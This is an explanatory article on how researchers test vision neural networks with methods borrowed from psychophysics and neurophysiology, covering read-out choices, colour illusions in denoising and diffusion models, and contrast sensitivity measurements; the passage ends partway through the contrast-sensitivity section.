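# Artificial psychophysics and artificial physiology: two ways to understand vision networks

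## Testing a vision network by its behaviour and by its units

A vision network is an artificial neural network that takes an image as input and produces an output such as the name of the object in a photograph, a cleaner copy of a noisy picture, or a label for every pixel. A training algorithm, not a programmer, sets the network's rules by adjusting millions of numbers until its outputs on a large set of example images come close to the desired ones. The trained network often works well, but researchers can learn almost nothing about why by reading the numbers. They have therefore borrowed methods from two sciences that face the same difficulty with people and animals. Psychophysics, a branch of experimental psychology that dates from the nineteenth century, measures how a person's judgements change as a stimulus changes. Sensory physiology records from neurons while an animal looks at images.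 Artificial psychophysics applies the first approach to networks by measuring their decisions about controlled images. Artificial physiology applies the second by measuring how single units or whole layers respond to such images.

### From an image to layers of responses

A unit, the building block of a network, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, applies a nonlinear function to the sum and sends the result to other units. Neurons inspired this design, but Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) describe units as highly simplified neurons, with little of the dynamics, connectivity and internal processing of real ones.

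In a convolutional network, each unit in the early layers takes its input from a small patch of the image, and the network applies the same set of weights, called a filter, at every position. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* (Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, 2018) describes step by step how this works in AlexNet, an object classifier from 2012. AlexNet takes an image of 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values each. The first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels and moving across the image in steps of four pixels. Each filter produces one number at each position, so the layer produces 96 grids of 55 by 55 numbers. Rectification then sets negative numbers to zero. Pooling keeps only the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood, which shrinks the grids to 27 by 27, and normalisation divides each value by a quantity that grows with the activity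 of neighbouring filters. The second layer applies its own filters to these results, and later layers continue in the same way. After the fifth layer, a grid of 6 by 6 positions remains, with 256 numbers at each. In the last three layers, every unit takes input from all units of the previous layer, and the final layer outputs 1,000 probabilities, one for each object category.

AlexNet has over 1.5 million units, but the great majority repeat the same filters at other positions. Pospisil and colleagues count 22,096 distinct units.

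### Four measurements borrowed from vision science

The receptive field of a unit is the part of the image that can affect its response, together with the pattern there that activates it. In AlexNet, the field grows from 11 pixels across in the first layer to at most 163 in the fifth. Many first-layer filters respond best to stripes of a particular orientation and width, as do many neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex.

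To obtain a tuning curve, an experimenter varies one property of the stimulus, keeps the rest fixed and plots the unit's response. For orientation the curve is often close to a Gaussian, r(θ) = r_max · exp(−(θ − μ)² / 2σ²), where μ is the preferred orientation and σ is the width of the tuning. The curve covers only a small part of the possible stimuli, so even a unit with a clean orientation curve may respond more strongly to something the experimenter didn't vary. Tsai and Cox (2015), in *Measuring and Understanding Sensory Representations within Deep Networks*, call the response over the vast space of possible images a "tuning landscape". They used optimisation algorithms to explore it in artificial neurons with few prior restrictions on the stimuli.

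Behaviour can be measured by a psychometric function and a threshold. Suppose an observer must report where the gap lies in a small ring, and the ring shrinks from trial to trial. The psychometric function plots the proportion of correct answers against ring size. It usually has an S shape, rising from guessing at small sizes to near-perfect performance at large ones. The threshold is the size at which the curve crosses a fixed rate, commonly 75 per cent in a two-alternative forced choice, where guessing alone gives 50. *Psychlab* (2018), a simulated psychology laboratory for artificial agents, brought these measurements to machine learning, arguing that because a threshold is in the units of the stimulus, an agent and a person can be compared on the same scale. A flat curve means that the property being varied has no effect on performance.

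### The two methods and their names

Computer vision researchers used the behavioural approach before it had a settled name. In *PsyPhy*, RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer (2016) objected to the common practice of ranking networks by average accuracy on photographs from the web. The conditions in such photographs are uncontrolled, so it is unclear what caused an error. Their software picks one view of an object for each class, degrades it in small steps, for example by blurring or rotating it, and plots accuracy at every step. It can run a two-alternative task, and it treats ordinary classification as a forced choice among all the classes.

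On the physiological side, Pospisil and colleagues coined "artiphysiology" for their work on AlexNet, because they characterised its units the way an electrophysiologist characterises neurons. In *Visual perception of liquids*, van Assen, Nishida and Fleming (2020) wrote of "virtual electrophysiology" for single units and "virtual fMRI", named after the brain-scanning technique, for whole layers. "Artificial psychophysics" appears in the title of a paper on colour by Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and Malo (2023), *Artificial psychophysics questions classical hue cancellation experiments*. The pairing of artificial psychophysics with artificial physiology, as alternatives an experimenter has to choose between, comes from *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* by Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026), the printed version of a talk in Bristol in June 2022. That paper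 also proposes ten tests of early vision.

There is some evidence that the two approaches agree across models. In *Psychophysical-Score*, RichardWebster, Dulay and colleagues (2022) collected about 2.7 million similarity judgements from 2,390 online workers and gave the same task to twelve vision models. They then compared the results with Brain-Score, a set of public benchmarks that compare network activity with recordings from monkeys. Models that matched human judgements better also tended to match neural activity better. The study covered only twelve models, ranging from a plain bank of stripe filters to networks designed after the brain, and its result concerns how models rank, so it does not show which units produce which judgement.

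### What a network permits, and what it lacks

A physiologist can record from only a few of a brain's neurons, has limited control over which ones, and doesn't have time to test every stimulus. These limits don't apply to an artificial network. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, a note on the advantages of studying artificial networks, points out that researchers routinely record every neuron's response to millions of natural images. An experimenter can also switch a unit off, change a weight, or retrain the network from another random start, as van Assen and colleagues did a hundred times.

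Noise is another difference, and it affects behavioural tests as much as recordings. A neuron's response to the same image varies from trial to trial, and so does a person's answer near threshold. This variation gives the human psychometric function its gradual slope. The units of a standard trained network have no noise. If a faint pattern changes any response even slightly, a perfect reader of the responses would detect it every time, so a threshold appears only after the experimenter adds noise or sets a minimum difference that counts as visible. *PsyPhy* gets a gradual curve because each point averages over many object classes, some of which fail earlier than others. Its slope reflects how much the images differ, not uncertainty about any one of them, so it is doubtful whether it can be compared with a human slope.

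The more serious problem is that most vision networks have no direct way to report whether they detect a stimulus. A person in a detection experiment presses a button. AlexNet's outputs are 1,000 object categories, none of which means "there is a faint grating on the left", and a denoising network outputs only another image. Vision-language models are an exception because they take a written question along with an image. Vila-Tomás and colleagues note that an experimenter can ask such a model whether it sees a pattern and derive a psychometric function from its replies, as with people. For most other networks, the experimenter has to construct the answer from unit responses.

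### The read-out argument

Vila-Tomás and colleagues see the problem in this construction. An experimenter must decide where in the network to read responses, what rule (the read-out) to apply to them, and whether to copy the human experiment or idealise it. Their argument about the read-out applies to both methods.

In a layer with n units, an image x produces a list of responses, r(x) = (r₁, …, rₙ). A human answers with a single yes or no, so the experimenter needs a function g that turns the list into one number, d = g(r(x)), and a criterion above which d counts as "visible". Artificial physiology can do without g only when it studies one unit at a time, because a claim about what a layer represents also requires a g.

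The decoder g can be made more powerful, going from a weighted sum to a trained classifier to a deep network. If the layer has lost no information about the image, different images give different lists of responses, and a flexible enough g can assign any answer to any list, including the answer a person would give. The form of the layer's responses then no longer matters. The retina is the extreme case. It contains the information that all later visual processing draws on, so an elaborate enough decoder could in principle recognise faces from retinal signals, but the retina is not a model of the rest of the visual brain. Finding information in a layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer works like any part of the brain, and a good score may be due to the decoder.

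Some decoding results are still informative. If a powerful decoder fails despite ample training data, that is fair evidence that the layer has discarded information the task needs. If a very simple decoder succeeds, its success is mostly due to the network, because the decoder is too simple to supply much of the behaviour itself. Success with a powerful decoder is ambiguous, and so is failure with a simple one, since the information may be present in a form that the simple decoder cannot use. A sensible control is to run the same decoder on the raw pixels, or on a copy of the network with random weights. If the score is similar, training the network contributed little to it.

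Vila-Tomás and colleagues recommend the simplest read-out that will do. In their own tests they use the Euclidean distance between the network's responses to a background with and without the test pattern, which is the square root of the summed squared changes in all units. This is the p = 2 case of the Minkowski sum, d = (Σ|Δrᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), whose exponent vision scientists have long argued over. The choice of p can change which pattern counts as more visible, even when the network stays the same. Suppose one pattern changes a single unit by 4 and another changes sixteen units by 1 each. With p = 2, both distances are 4, so the patterns count as equally visible. With p = 1, the second pattern's distance is 16, four times the first's. With very large p, it falls towards 1, a quarter of the first's. A trained classifier in effect learns its own measure of distance, giving some units more weight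 than others.

The choice of which layer to read from also matters, because a property of human vision may arise at one stage of processing and change at the next. Brain-Score matches each layer to a brain area on a separate set of data, then reads from the layer that matches best. Another solution is to build the network so that particular layers correspond to particular stages from the start. Neither settles whether the read-out is part of the model, which Vila-Tomás and colleagues leave open. If the read-out is included, researchers need to explain where in the brain that computation happens, but without it the model produces no behaviour by itself.

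### Copying the human experiment or idealising it

A literal replication follows the human experiment's stimuli, task and procedure. An idealised test measures the same property but skips steps that exist only because nobody can read a person's inner responses. Vila-Tomás and colleagues illustrate the difference with spectral sensitivity, the strength of a system's response to light of each wavelength. In the literal version, the experimenter adjusts the energy of each light until the network's response equals its response to a standard light, then takes the ratio of the two energies. In the idealised version, all the lights have equal energy, and the experimenter measures how far each one moves the network's response from a common reference.

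The idealised equal-energy test, which uses darkness as its reference, can give a different sensitivity curve from matching. Suppose a channel's response is f(s·E), where s is the sensitivity to a wavelength, E is the energy of the light, and f is any increasing function with f(0) = 0. Matching finds the energy at which f(s·E) = f(s₀·E₀), where s₀ and E₀ are the values for the reference light. Since f is increasing, s·E must equal s₀·E₀, so s/s₀ = E₀/E whatever the shape of f. The equal-energy test returns f(s·E), which does depend on that shape. If f is a square root, a wavelength with a quarter of the peak sensitivity yields half the peak response, so the measured curve is too flat. If f is linear, the two tests agree.

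Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019) argue in *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* that reading a shift in a network's responses as a shift in perceived colour requires an assumption about how the network interprets those responses. Matching assumes only that equal responses mean equal appearance, and it gives results in the same units as human data. The experimenter still has to choose which layer's responses must be equal and how to measure distance when a match is inexact.

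Most tests fall between the two poles. *PsyPhy* uses psychology's forced-choice task but starts from the view of an object that produces the network's strongest correct response, whereas experimenters working with people assume that a familiar view will suit everyone. The hue-cancellation study adjusts four coloured lights at once, although human observers adjusted them one at a time. Researchers have to argue case by case whether such differences matter. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, a checklist for such studies, acknowledges that equivalent conditions can be very hard to arrange and recommends that researchers state the differences and account for them in the analysis.

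### Explaining a network and judging it as a model of people

How much this matters depends on what the test is for. One aim is to explain the network itself by finding which properties of an image affect its output and which units are responsible. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends psychophysics for this purpose, on the ground that it is too early to search for mechanisms while the behaviour is poorly understood. For this aim, a curve unlike a human's is as good a finding as a humanlike one. The read-out should use the information that the network's own later layers use, because information that only an outside decoder can extract does not affect what the network does.

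The other aim is to judge the network as a model of human vision. Networks are attractive candidates because they accept actual images, whereas psychologists' models typically cannot identify objects in photographs (Bowers et al., 2022). Green, Hu and colleagues (2026), for example, test whether networks can predict people's perceptual decisions about new stimuli before those people see them, which earlier models of neural populations generally could not do. Human data are the standard here, so a mismatch between the human and network test procedures can ruin the comparison. A decoder fitted to human answers can also produce the agreement that the test was meant to detect.

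Many studies pursue both aims. Pospisil and colleagues want to give physiologists a working model of neurons that respond to shape, and engineers a way to understand an opaque program. Van Assen and colleagues compared their network's judgements with people's before examining any units, because the units interested them only if the network behaved enough like people. Vila-Tomás and colleagues rank networks by their similarity to human vision. They also recommend their tests to engineers who have no interest in that similarity, because human vision adapts well to changes in light and contrast, and a network that fails the tests may adapt badly.

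## Brightness and colour illusions measured both ways in the same networks

A grey square looks darker on a white background than on a black one, although it sends the same light to the eye in both cases. Vision scientists call this effect contrast, because the appearance of the target (here, the square) shifts away from that of its surround. They call the effect assimilation when the appearance shifts towards the surround, as it does in other patterns. Both effects are convenient for testing a network because the experimenter can keep the target fixed, change only its surround, and check whether the network's response shifts in the same direction as human perception.

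Corney and Lotto (2007), in *What Are Lightness Illusions and Why Do We See Them?*, trained networks to estimate the reflectance of surfaces in artificial scenes under uneven light. The networks' errors resembled human brightness contrast. They also resembled White's illusion, a case of assimilation, but only if the training scenes were three-dimensional. Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, found similar effects in very small networks trained only to clean up photographs. The group then applied a physiological and a psychophysical measurement to the same networks, and the two measurements led to opposite conclusions. This study appeared as a 2019 preprint and was revised as Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2020), *Color illusions also deceive CNNs for low-level vision tasks*, which adds a network and corrects some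 figures.

### Six small networks and two large ones

Gomez-Villa and colleagues trained six networks. Three have two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of eight filters each, and three have four hidden layers of 24 filters each. Every filter covers 5 by 5 pixels, and every network takes in a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels and returns another of the same size. At each depth, one network learned to remove random noise, one to remove blur, and one to remove both at once, which the group calls restoration. The researchers made the training images by damaging ordinary photographs, then trained each network to reduce the mean squared difference between its output and the undamaged original, without using any human judgements.

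For comparison, they added a 17-layer denoiser that Zhang and colleagues published in 2017, which was then among the best available. The 2020 version also includes a 21-layer deblurring network by Tao and colleagues.

All eight networks output an image, so the experimenter can treat the output colour at a target's position as the network's response to that target. Both measurements use this response, but in different ways.

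### Response shifts at a fixed target

The physiological measurement used five classical illusions, each in greyscale and in colour. In four of them, physically identical targets appear in two different contexts. The targets are large squares in the Dungeon illusion, rings among other rings in Hong-Shevell, short bars across stripes in White, and discs on a gradually changing background in the gradient illusion. The fifth, the Chevreul illusion, is a staircase of uniform bands, each of which looks lighter along the edge next to its darker neighbour. A network passes if its output differs between the two targets, or across a band, in the direction that people report. The test can check only the direction of an effect because the human standard is a verbal description of how the figures look.

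The counts below follow the network-by-network results in the preprint for greyscale and in the 2020 version for colour.

| Illusion | Greyscale: small networks in the human direction | Greyscale: 17-layer denoiser | Colour: small networks clearly in the human direction | Colour: 17-layer denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dungeon | 5 of 6 | human direction, tiny | 6 of 6 | very weak |
| Hong-Shevell | 6 of 6 | fails | 4 of 6 | negligible |
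| White | 6 of 6 | fails | 5 of 6 | negligible |
| Gradient | 5 of 6 | human direction, tiny | 0 of 6 | human direction, weak |
| Chevreul | 4 of 6 | fails | 4 of 6 | fails |

The small networks agree with people in 26 of 30 greyscale cases, though some of these are weak. Gomez-Villa and colleagues put the rate at about 80 per cent. In colour the rate is about two thirds. Some of the shifts are very large. In the colour Dungeon figure, both targets have a red value of 0.58 and a green value of 1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two-layer denoiser outputs 0.77 red and 0.38 green for the left target, and 0.27 red and 0.76 green for the right one. People also see the left target as more orange and the right as greener. The 17-layer denoiser outputs 0.59 red and 0.98 green on the left, and 0.56 red and 0.98 green on the right, which is almost the original colour.

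The 17-layer network fails three of the five greyscale illusions because it hardly alters the images. For an engineer that is the correct behaviour, since the figures contain no noise to remove, but it is less clear whether it is a failure for a model of vision. Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021) argue in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* that researchers often do not know which human functions a model has to reproduce, and therefore what would falsify it, and they use illusions as one example.

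The small networks' successes also depend on the size of the pattern and the number of layers, although the trends in the restoration networks did not change when training was repeated from ten random starts or with a different nonlinear function in the units. In the 2018 study, a denoiser with one hidden layer showed a strong greyscale Dungeon effect for targets 4 pixels wide and none at 8 pixels. With filters of 15 by 15 pixels, shrinking the targets from 4 pixels to 3 turned assimilation into contrast. A deblurring network with one hidden layer shifted the wrong way on the same figure, whereas its two-layer successor shifted the right way. Two 5-by-5 filters in sequence combine light from 9 by 9 pixels, so the response to a target of this size inevitably includes much of the surround. Shifting the right way on one version of a figure is therefore modest evidence of humanlike processing.

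### A simulated colour match

For the psychophysical measurement, Gomez-Villa and colleagues simulated an experiment that had been done on people. Ware and Cowan (1982), in *Changes in Perceived Color Due to Chromatic Interactions*, had observers match fifteen test colours, both alone and in the presence of five other colours. In this kind of asymmetric match, the observer looks at a test colour on a coloured surround and adjusts a second patch, on a neutral background, until the two patches look the same. The distance between the test colour and the chosen colour is the strength of the illusion.

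For a network, "looks the same" becomes "gives the same response". Let r(t, s) be the network's output over the target area when colour t lies on surround s, and let w be the neutral background. The match is the colour

t′ = argmin over t* of ‖ r(t*, w) − r(t, s) ‖,

the candidate t* whose response on the neutral background comes closest, in Euclidean distance, to the response to the test in its context. The researchers found it by trying every combination of red, green and blue between 0 and 255 in steps of 8, which comes to roughly 33,000 candidates per match.

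Suppose a toy network has a single colour channel, and its output at the target is 0.8 times the target's value plus 0.2 times the surround's. A target of 100 on a surround of 200 gives 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 120. On a neutral background of 100, the matching target t′ must satisfy 0.8t′ + 0.2 × 100 = 120, so t′ = 125. The match has shifted from 100 towards the surround's value, which is assimilation. Contrast would give a match below 100. The surround raised the output by 20, from 100 to 120, but the effect measured by matching is 25 in stimulus units, the same units as human matches.

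The simulation covered nine test colours and three surrounds (red, green and blue), all at equal luminance. Restoration networks from different random starts made matches that did not overlap with the test colour in 93 per cent of cases, so the illusions were not an accident of training. Ware and Cowan's human observers showed contrast, but all six small networks showed the opposite effect, assimilation. In the two-layer networks the displacements were much smaller than in people, and in the four-layer networks they were about as large. The 17-layer denoiser showed almost no illusion, with slight contrast in some cases. Only the 21-layer deblurring network showed appreciable contrast, though less than people did.

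The ranking therefore reverses under the second measurement. The small networks, which were more humanlike under the first, have illusions of the wrong kind. The 21-layer network is the closest to human observers, although it did poorly on most of the five figures.

### Why the verdicts differ

Gomez-Villa and colleagues point out that using response shifts, unlike matching, requires assuming that the output image is what the network "perceives". This assumption is plausible for a denoiser, whose input and output are both expressed in red, green and blue values, but it has no obvious meaning for a network that outputs object categories.

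That difference cannot easily explain a reversal of direction. With one colour channel, suppose the response F(t, s) increases with the target's value t. If surround s₁ produces a higher response to a given target than surround s₂ does, the match for s₁ must also be higher, because only a higher value on the neutral background can produce the higher response. Shifts and matches therefore always agree in direction. With three interacting channels they could disagree, but it is more likely that they disagreed because the images changed along with the method. People see assimilation in the Dungeon and White figures, so a network that lets colour leak from the surround into the target will agree with them. The same leak makes the network disagree with people in the plain layout of the matching experiment, where they see contrast.

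The study's data support this reading, since the two methods broadly agree where the images are alike. The colour gradient illusion is the figure closest to the matching layout, as the preprint points out. Under the shift measurement, too, all six small networks failed on this illusion, while both large networks moved in the human direction.

To explain the leak, Gomez-Villa and colleagues approximated each network by a single matrix M, which multiplies the input image to give roughly the network's output. They estimated M by regression from 130,000 small image patches and the network's responses to them. For the two-layer restoration network, this approximation reproduces about 93 per cent of the energy of the response to natural images. In the colour channels, M mostly blurs, which spreads the surround's hue into the target. In the lightness channel, it also suppresses very coarse variation,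 and the resulting filters resemble human contrast sensitivity functions. This difference between the channels may explain why the small networks passed the greyscale gradient figure and failed the coloured one. The matching experiment held luminance constant, so it tested only the colour channels, where the networks are weakest.

The group also considered whether the large networks behave differently because they are less linear, but nonlinearity alone does not predict the result. The preprint favoured this explanation more, because it reported that the linear approximation accounted for only 40 per cent of the 17-layer denoiser's response. The 2020 version revises that figure to 84 per cent and reports 94 per cent for the 21-layer deblurring network. The four-layer deblurring network, at 93 per cent, is almost as linear but has illusions in the opposite direction. Gomez-Villa and colleagues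 also suggest that the large networks are too specialised to respond to images without noise or blur. Adding noise or blur to the illusion figures would test this directly.

### What matching leaves open

The preprint concludes that matching makes networks and people "completely comparable", while the 2020 version more cautiously describes a quantitative comparison in the same units. The caution is justified because the simulation had to use slightly less saturated surrounds, and because chromatic aberration, the eye's failure to focus all wavelengths at the same distance, significantly affected the matches made by Ware and Cowan's observers. Ware and Cowan repeated the measurements with a correcting lens, and the corrected matches are the fairer standard for a network, which has no lens.

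The choice of layer is a larger gap. Gomez-Villa and colleagues matched the output image, and for a restoration network that choice partly decides the result. An ideal denoiser returns a clean image unchanged, so r(t, s) = t on every surround and the match is always the test colour. The better a network restores images, the closer its measured illusion comes to zero, whatever happens in its inner layers. This alone may explain why the 17-layer denoiser showed almost no illusions.

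Matching at another layer can even reverse the direction of the illusion. Suppose an inner layer computes the target minus 0.3 times the surround, and a later layer adds back half of the surround, so the output is the target plus 0.2 times the surround. With the values used above (target 100, surround 200, neutral background 100), matching at the output gives 120, which is assimilation. At the inner layer, the matching value t′ satisfies t′ − 0.3 × 100 = 100 − 0.3 × 200, so t′ = 70, which is contrast. Both matches are exact and in human units. The 2020 version notes that matching is possible at any inner layer and suggests using it to find the layers with a humanlike representation. This is a reasonable way to explore a network, but if a researcher tries twenty layers and reports the one that agrees with people, the choice of layer is a fitted parameter, and the agreement needs to be confirmed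 on new stimuli. Vila-Tomás and colleagues also do not settle whether to read from a single layer or from all of them together.

Matching is also harder in inner layers, because the experimenter can adjust only three numbers (red, green and blue), while a layer may have hundreds of responses around the target. An exact match therefore usually doesn't exist. The equation still returns the nearest candidate, but which candidate is nearest depends on the distance measure. Reporting the remaining distance along with the match would help. Even a small distance doesn't guarantee that the network is humanlike, though, because in some experiments, such as hue cancellation, a network with nothing humanlike in it can produce an exact match.

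### Illusions in diffusion models

Later work extended the shift measurement to much larger networks. Gomez-Villa, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Art of Deception*, a paper presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2025, studied diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise and produces a picture by cleaning up pure noise in many steps. A procedure called DDIM inversion runs these steps backwards and turns a given image into noise:

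z_t = √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε(z_t, t).

Here z₀ is the original image, z_t is its state after t steps, ε is the network's estimate of the noise, and ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0. In a model that works directly on pixels, two identical targets stay identical in the first term, so any difference must come from the network's estimate in the second. The researchers stopped after a few steps and compared the brightness and colour of the targets. Most of their tests used Stable Diffusion, which works on a compressed version of the image, so they had to decode each intermediate state into pixels. The supplement to *The Art of Deception* (2025) reports the same brightness effect in DeepFloyd, which needs no such decoding.

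For most of the illusions, the intermediate images shifted in the same direction as human perception. On the colour illusions in the GVIL collection, the model matched human perception in 96.7 per cent of cases after ten steps, against 21.3 per cent for the group's earlier denoiser. On BRI3L, a set of 22,366 greyscale illusions in which the target should look darker, it scored 100 per cent under the most lenient criterion. But the compression stage alone scored 73 per cent under that criterion, so passing it means little. Under the strictest criterion, which requires marked darkening, the compression stage scored zero and the diffusion model 84 per cent. Even this score is based only on the target region, with no comparison patch, so a general darkening of the image would also raise it.

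The result now depends on the number of steps, as it depended on the layer before. Under the strict criterion, the BRI3L score was 44 per cent after five steps and 84 per cent after ten. With more steps, the image dissolves into noise and small targets disappear. Human vision provides no basis for choosing when to stop. Gomez-Villa and colleagues also did not perform any matches, so the strength of these illusions in human units is unknown.

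Guided by the measured shift, a diffusion model generated 40 pictures in which two identical patches ought to look different, along with 40 control pictures made without that guidance. Fifteen observers called the patches different in 64 per cent of the guided pictures and 13 per cent of the controls. The measurement thus predicted how people would see new pictures, which is a harder test than reproducing textbook figures. The evidence is less specific to diffusion models than it seems, because two classical filter models of human vision, ODOG and CIWAM, also detected far more illusions as the guidance grew stronger. ODOG's rate under the strict criterion rose from 0.3 to 61 per cent. Perhaps the guidance mostly produces ordinary contrast between patch and background, whose effects much simpler models also predict.

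Later replications use other tasks. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) cites work by Saha and colleagues (2026) in which networks that reconstruct images from edges reproduce filling-in, the illusion of colour or brightness spreading across an empty surface. The most relevant follow-up for the choice of layer is *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (Ranka and Chopra, 2026), which recorded from the inner layers of six denoising models and three classifiers as they processed 35 colour illusions, each with two physically identical regions. In the main model, the difference between the responses to the two regions peaked in the middle of the network, at about two thirds of a standard deviation, and had nearly vanished at the output.

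Ranka and Chopra then switched off 140 channels that distinguished the regions. This reduced the difference in a later layer by 44 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for random sets of channels. When they chose the channels on some images and tested them on others, the typical reduction fell to 22 per cent. In all four models they tried, copying the responses to an illusion into the processing of an image without one left the output pixels unchanged. On this evidence, an experimenter who looks only at a diffusion model's output can miss an effect of context inside the model. Ranka and Chopra suspect that the shifts in *The Art of Deception* arise instead because the added noise destroys a target's context faster than the target itself.

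Their inner signal is also open to question, because a layer whose units take in a wide area will respond differently to identical regions in different surroundings, whether or not the difference corresponds to anything like perceived colour. One of their controls, removing the context, shrinks the difference in either case. For simple greyscale figures, the responses in some layers did follow FLODOG, a model of human brightness perception, with rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.78. For the colour illusions the correlation was close to zero, as expected, since FLODOG models only brightness. An asymmetric match at the middle layer, using colours from Ware and Cowan's experiment, would show whether the signal there moves towards the surround or away from it, and by how much.

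## Contrast sensitivity measured with different read-outs

In the illusion studies, whether a network looked humanlike could depend on which layer the experimenter read. We can use contrast sensitivity to see how much the read-out itself matters, because researchers have measured it in networks in at least four ways. They have compared an output image with the input, trained a classifier on a network's responses, calculated the distance between the responses to two images, and asked a network questions in words. Their conclusions differ widely. Akbarinia, Morgenstern and Gegenfurtner (2023), in *Contrast sensitivity function in deep networks*, concluded that networks "model the human CSF faithfully". Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human...*, tested 45 models and found none that followed the human curve.

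### The human curve

Experimenters measure contrast sensitivity with gratings, which are striped patterns whose luminance follows a sine wave. The contrast of a grating is (L_max − L_min) / (L_max + L_min), where L_max and L_min are the luminances of its lightest and darkest points. It runs from 0 for a uniform field to 1 for stripes that reach black. Spatial frequency is the number of stripe cycles per degree of visual angle, and a degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. In a two-alternative forced-choice task, the observer sees a faint grating and a uniform field and has to pick the grating. The threshold is the contrast at which the observer is correct 75 per cent of the time. Sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold, so a threshold of 0.005 gives a sensitivity of 200. Sensitivity as a function of spatial frequency is called the contrast sensitivity function, or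 CSF.

The human CSF for luminance gratings is band-pass, peaking at middle frequencies and falling on both sides. Cai and colleagues put the peak between 2 and 4 cycles per degree, depending on luminance and other conditions. They attribute the fall at low frequencies to lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring cells suppress each other, making vision less sensitive to gradual changes in illumination. The fall at high frequencies comes from the optics of the eye. For gratings that vary only in colour, from red to green or from yellow to blue, the curve is low-pass, meaning sensitivity is highest for coarse patterns and declines steadily as they get finer.

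The CSF describes only barely visible patterns. In 1975 Georgeson and Sullivan asked observers to adjust one grating until its contrast appeared to match that of a reference grating at 5 cycles per degree. The matches followed the CSF when the reference was faint but were nearly flat when it was strong, so a grating of the same high contrast looked about equally strong at every frequency. Vision scientists call this contrast constancy. It complicates the network studies because several of them use gratings that a person would see easily, and at high contrast a humanlike system should give a flat curve.

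### Reading the restored image

Li, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022), in *Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Autoencoders*, used the most idealised of the four methods. Their autoencoders are convolutional networks that take in an image and return an image, and the researchers trained some of them to remove noise and blur like those in the retinal image. They then sent a grating of frequency f through the network and calculated

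S(f) = σ_out(f) / σ_in(f),

where σ is the standard deviation of the pixel values in the output or input image. If a grating goes in with a standard deviation of 0.10 and comes out with 0.05, the sensitivity is 0.5. The method needs no threshold and no decision, because the experimenter can read the remaining strength of the grating from the output image.

The ratio is closely related to a Euclidean distance. The standard deviation of an image is its Euclidean distance from a uniform image of the same mean, divided by the square root of the number of pixels. The square root cancels in the ratio. If the network returns a uniform image unchanged and preserves the mean, S(f) is the distance between the grating and the uniform field at the output, divided by the same distance at the input. Vila-Tomás and colleagues therefore list the study among those that use Euclidean distances.

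The gratings had contrasts from 0.07 to 0.6, well above the human threshold at the frequencies people see best. This range is reasonable because a noiseless network has no threshold, photographs rarely contain very faint patterns on a uniform background, and very strong gratings push the responses towards saturation. But Vila-Tomás and colleagues point out that the slope of these autoencoders' responses decreases as contrast rises, so measuring at 0.07 would give a different sensitivity from measuring at 0.6.

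The best convolutional network reproduced the human curves with an error of 24.4 in units of sensitivity, about 11 per cent of the maximum, and the worst with an error of 33.1, about 15 per cent. S(f) is a ratio of pixel variations, while human sensitivity exceeds 200 at its peak, so calculating these errors requires putting the two on a common scale. The errors therefore measure how closely the shapes of the curves match, not how faint a grating the network could detect. The match also depended on the training task. Humanlike curves appeared in networks trained to remove noise and blur, but not in networks trained to adapt to coloured light or to reproduce an image after squeezing it through a narrow layer.

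A textbook result in signal processing suggests why restoration might produce a band-pass curve. Suppose the image has power P(f) at each frequency, the optics multiply its amplitude by H(f), and the noise has constant power N. The linear filter with the smallest mean squared error then has the gain

W(f) = H(f)·P(f) / (H(f)²·P(f) + N).

The power of natural images falls roughly as 1/f². Suppose P/N = 1000/f² and H is 1, 0.5 and 0.05 at 1, 8 and 32 cycles per degree. The gain is then 1.0 at the lowest frequency, 1.6 at the middle one, where the filter undoes the blur, and 0.05 at the highest, where it suppresses the noise. If the colour signal has a hundredth of the power, the gains become 0.9, 0.08 and less than 0.001, which is a low-pass curve. This fits the study's finding that a purely linear network matched the human curves as well as the best convolutional one.

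The comparison also depends on where the eye's blur enters. People look at gratings through their own optics, so an observer with this filter would have a sensitivity proportional to H(f)·W(f), which is 1.0, 0.8 and 0.002, with no peak in the middle. In this simple model, restoration explains a band-pass curve only after the researcher removes the effect of the eye's optics from the human data.

Deeper autoencoders restored images better but matched the human curves less well. Li and colleagues warn that a network can get better at a plausible goal of vision while becoming less like human vision, perhaps because its units and architecture are unrealistic. The read-out may also contribute, as it may have with the illusions. A network that restored images perfectly would return a clean grating unchanged, so S(f) would equal 1 at every frequency. Adding the training noise and blur to the gratings,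 or measuring in an inner layer, would help to separate the two explanations.

### A classifier that compares contrasts

Akbarinia and colleagues stayed closer to the human procedure. They collected 240 networks already trained on tasks ranging from denoising to object recognition and froze their weights. They then trained a linear classifier to pick the higher-contrast image of two natural images, using the responses of a chosen layer. They tested the classifier on a two-alternative forced choice in which one of the two images contained a grating, at various orientations and frequencies.

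The classifier is small. In one example in the project's software notes on Ecosyste.ms, the layer has 64 channels, and the software divides each channel into a 2 by 2 grid and averages the values in each region. This gives 256 numbers per image, or 512 for the pair, which the classifier combines into two outputs, one for each image.

The resulting curves had the main human features, an inverted U for luminance and two similar low-pass curves for colour. Networks trained on low-level tasks such as denoising or autoencoding came closest to the human curves, but similar ones also appeared in networks trained to detect edges or recognise objects. They appeared in every architecture, in the early layers of some and in the middle or final layers of others.

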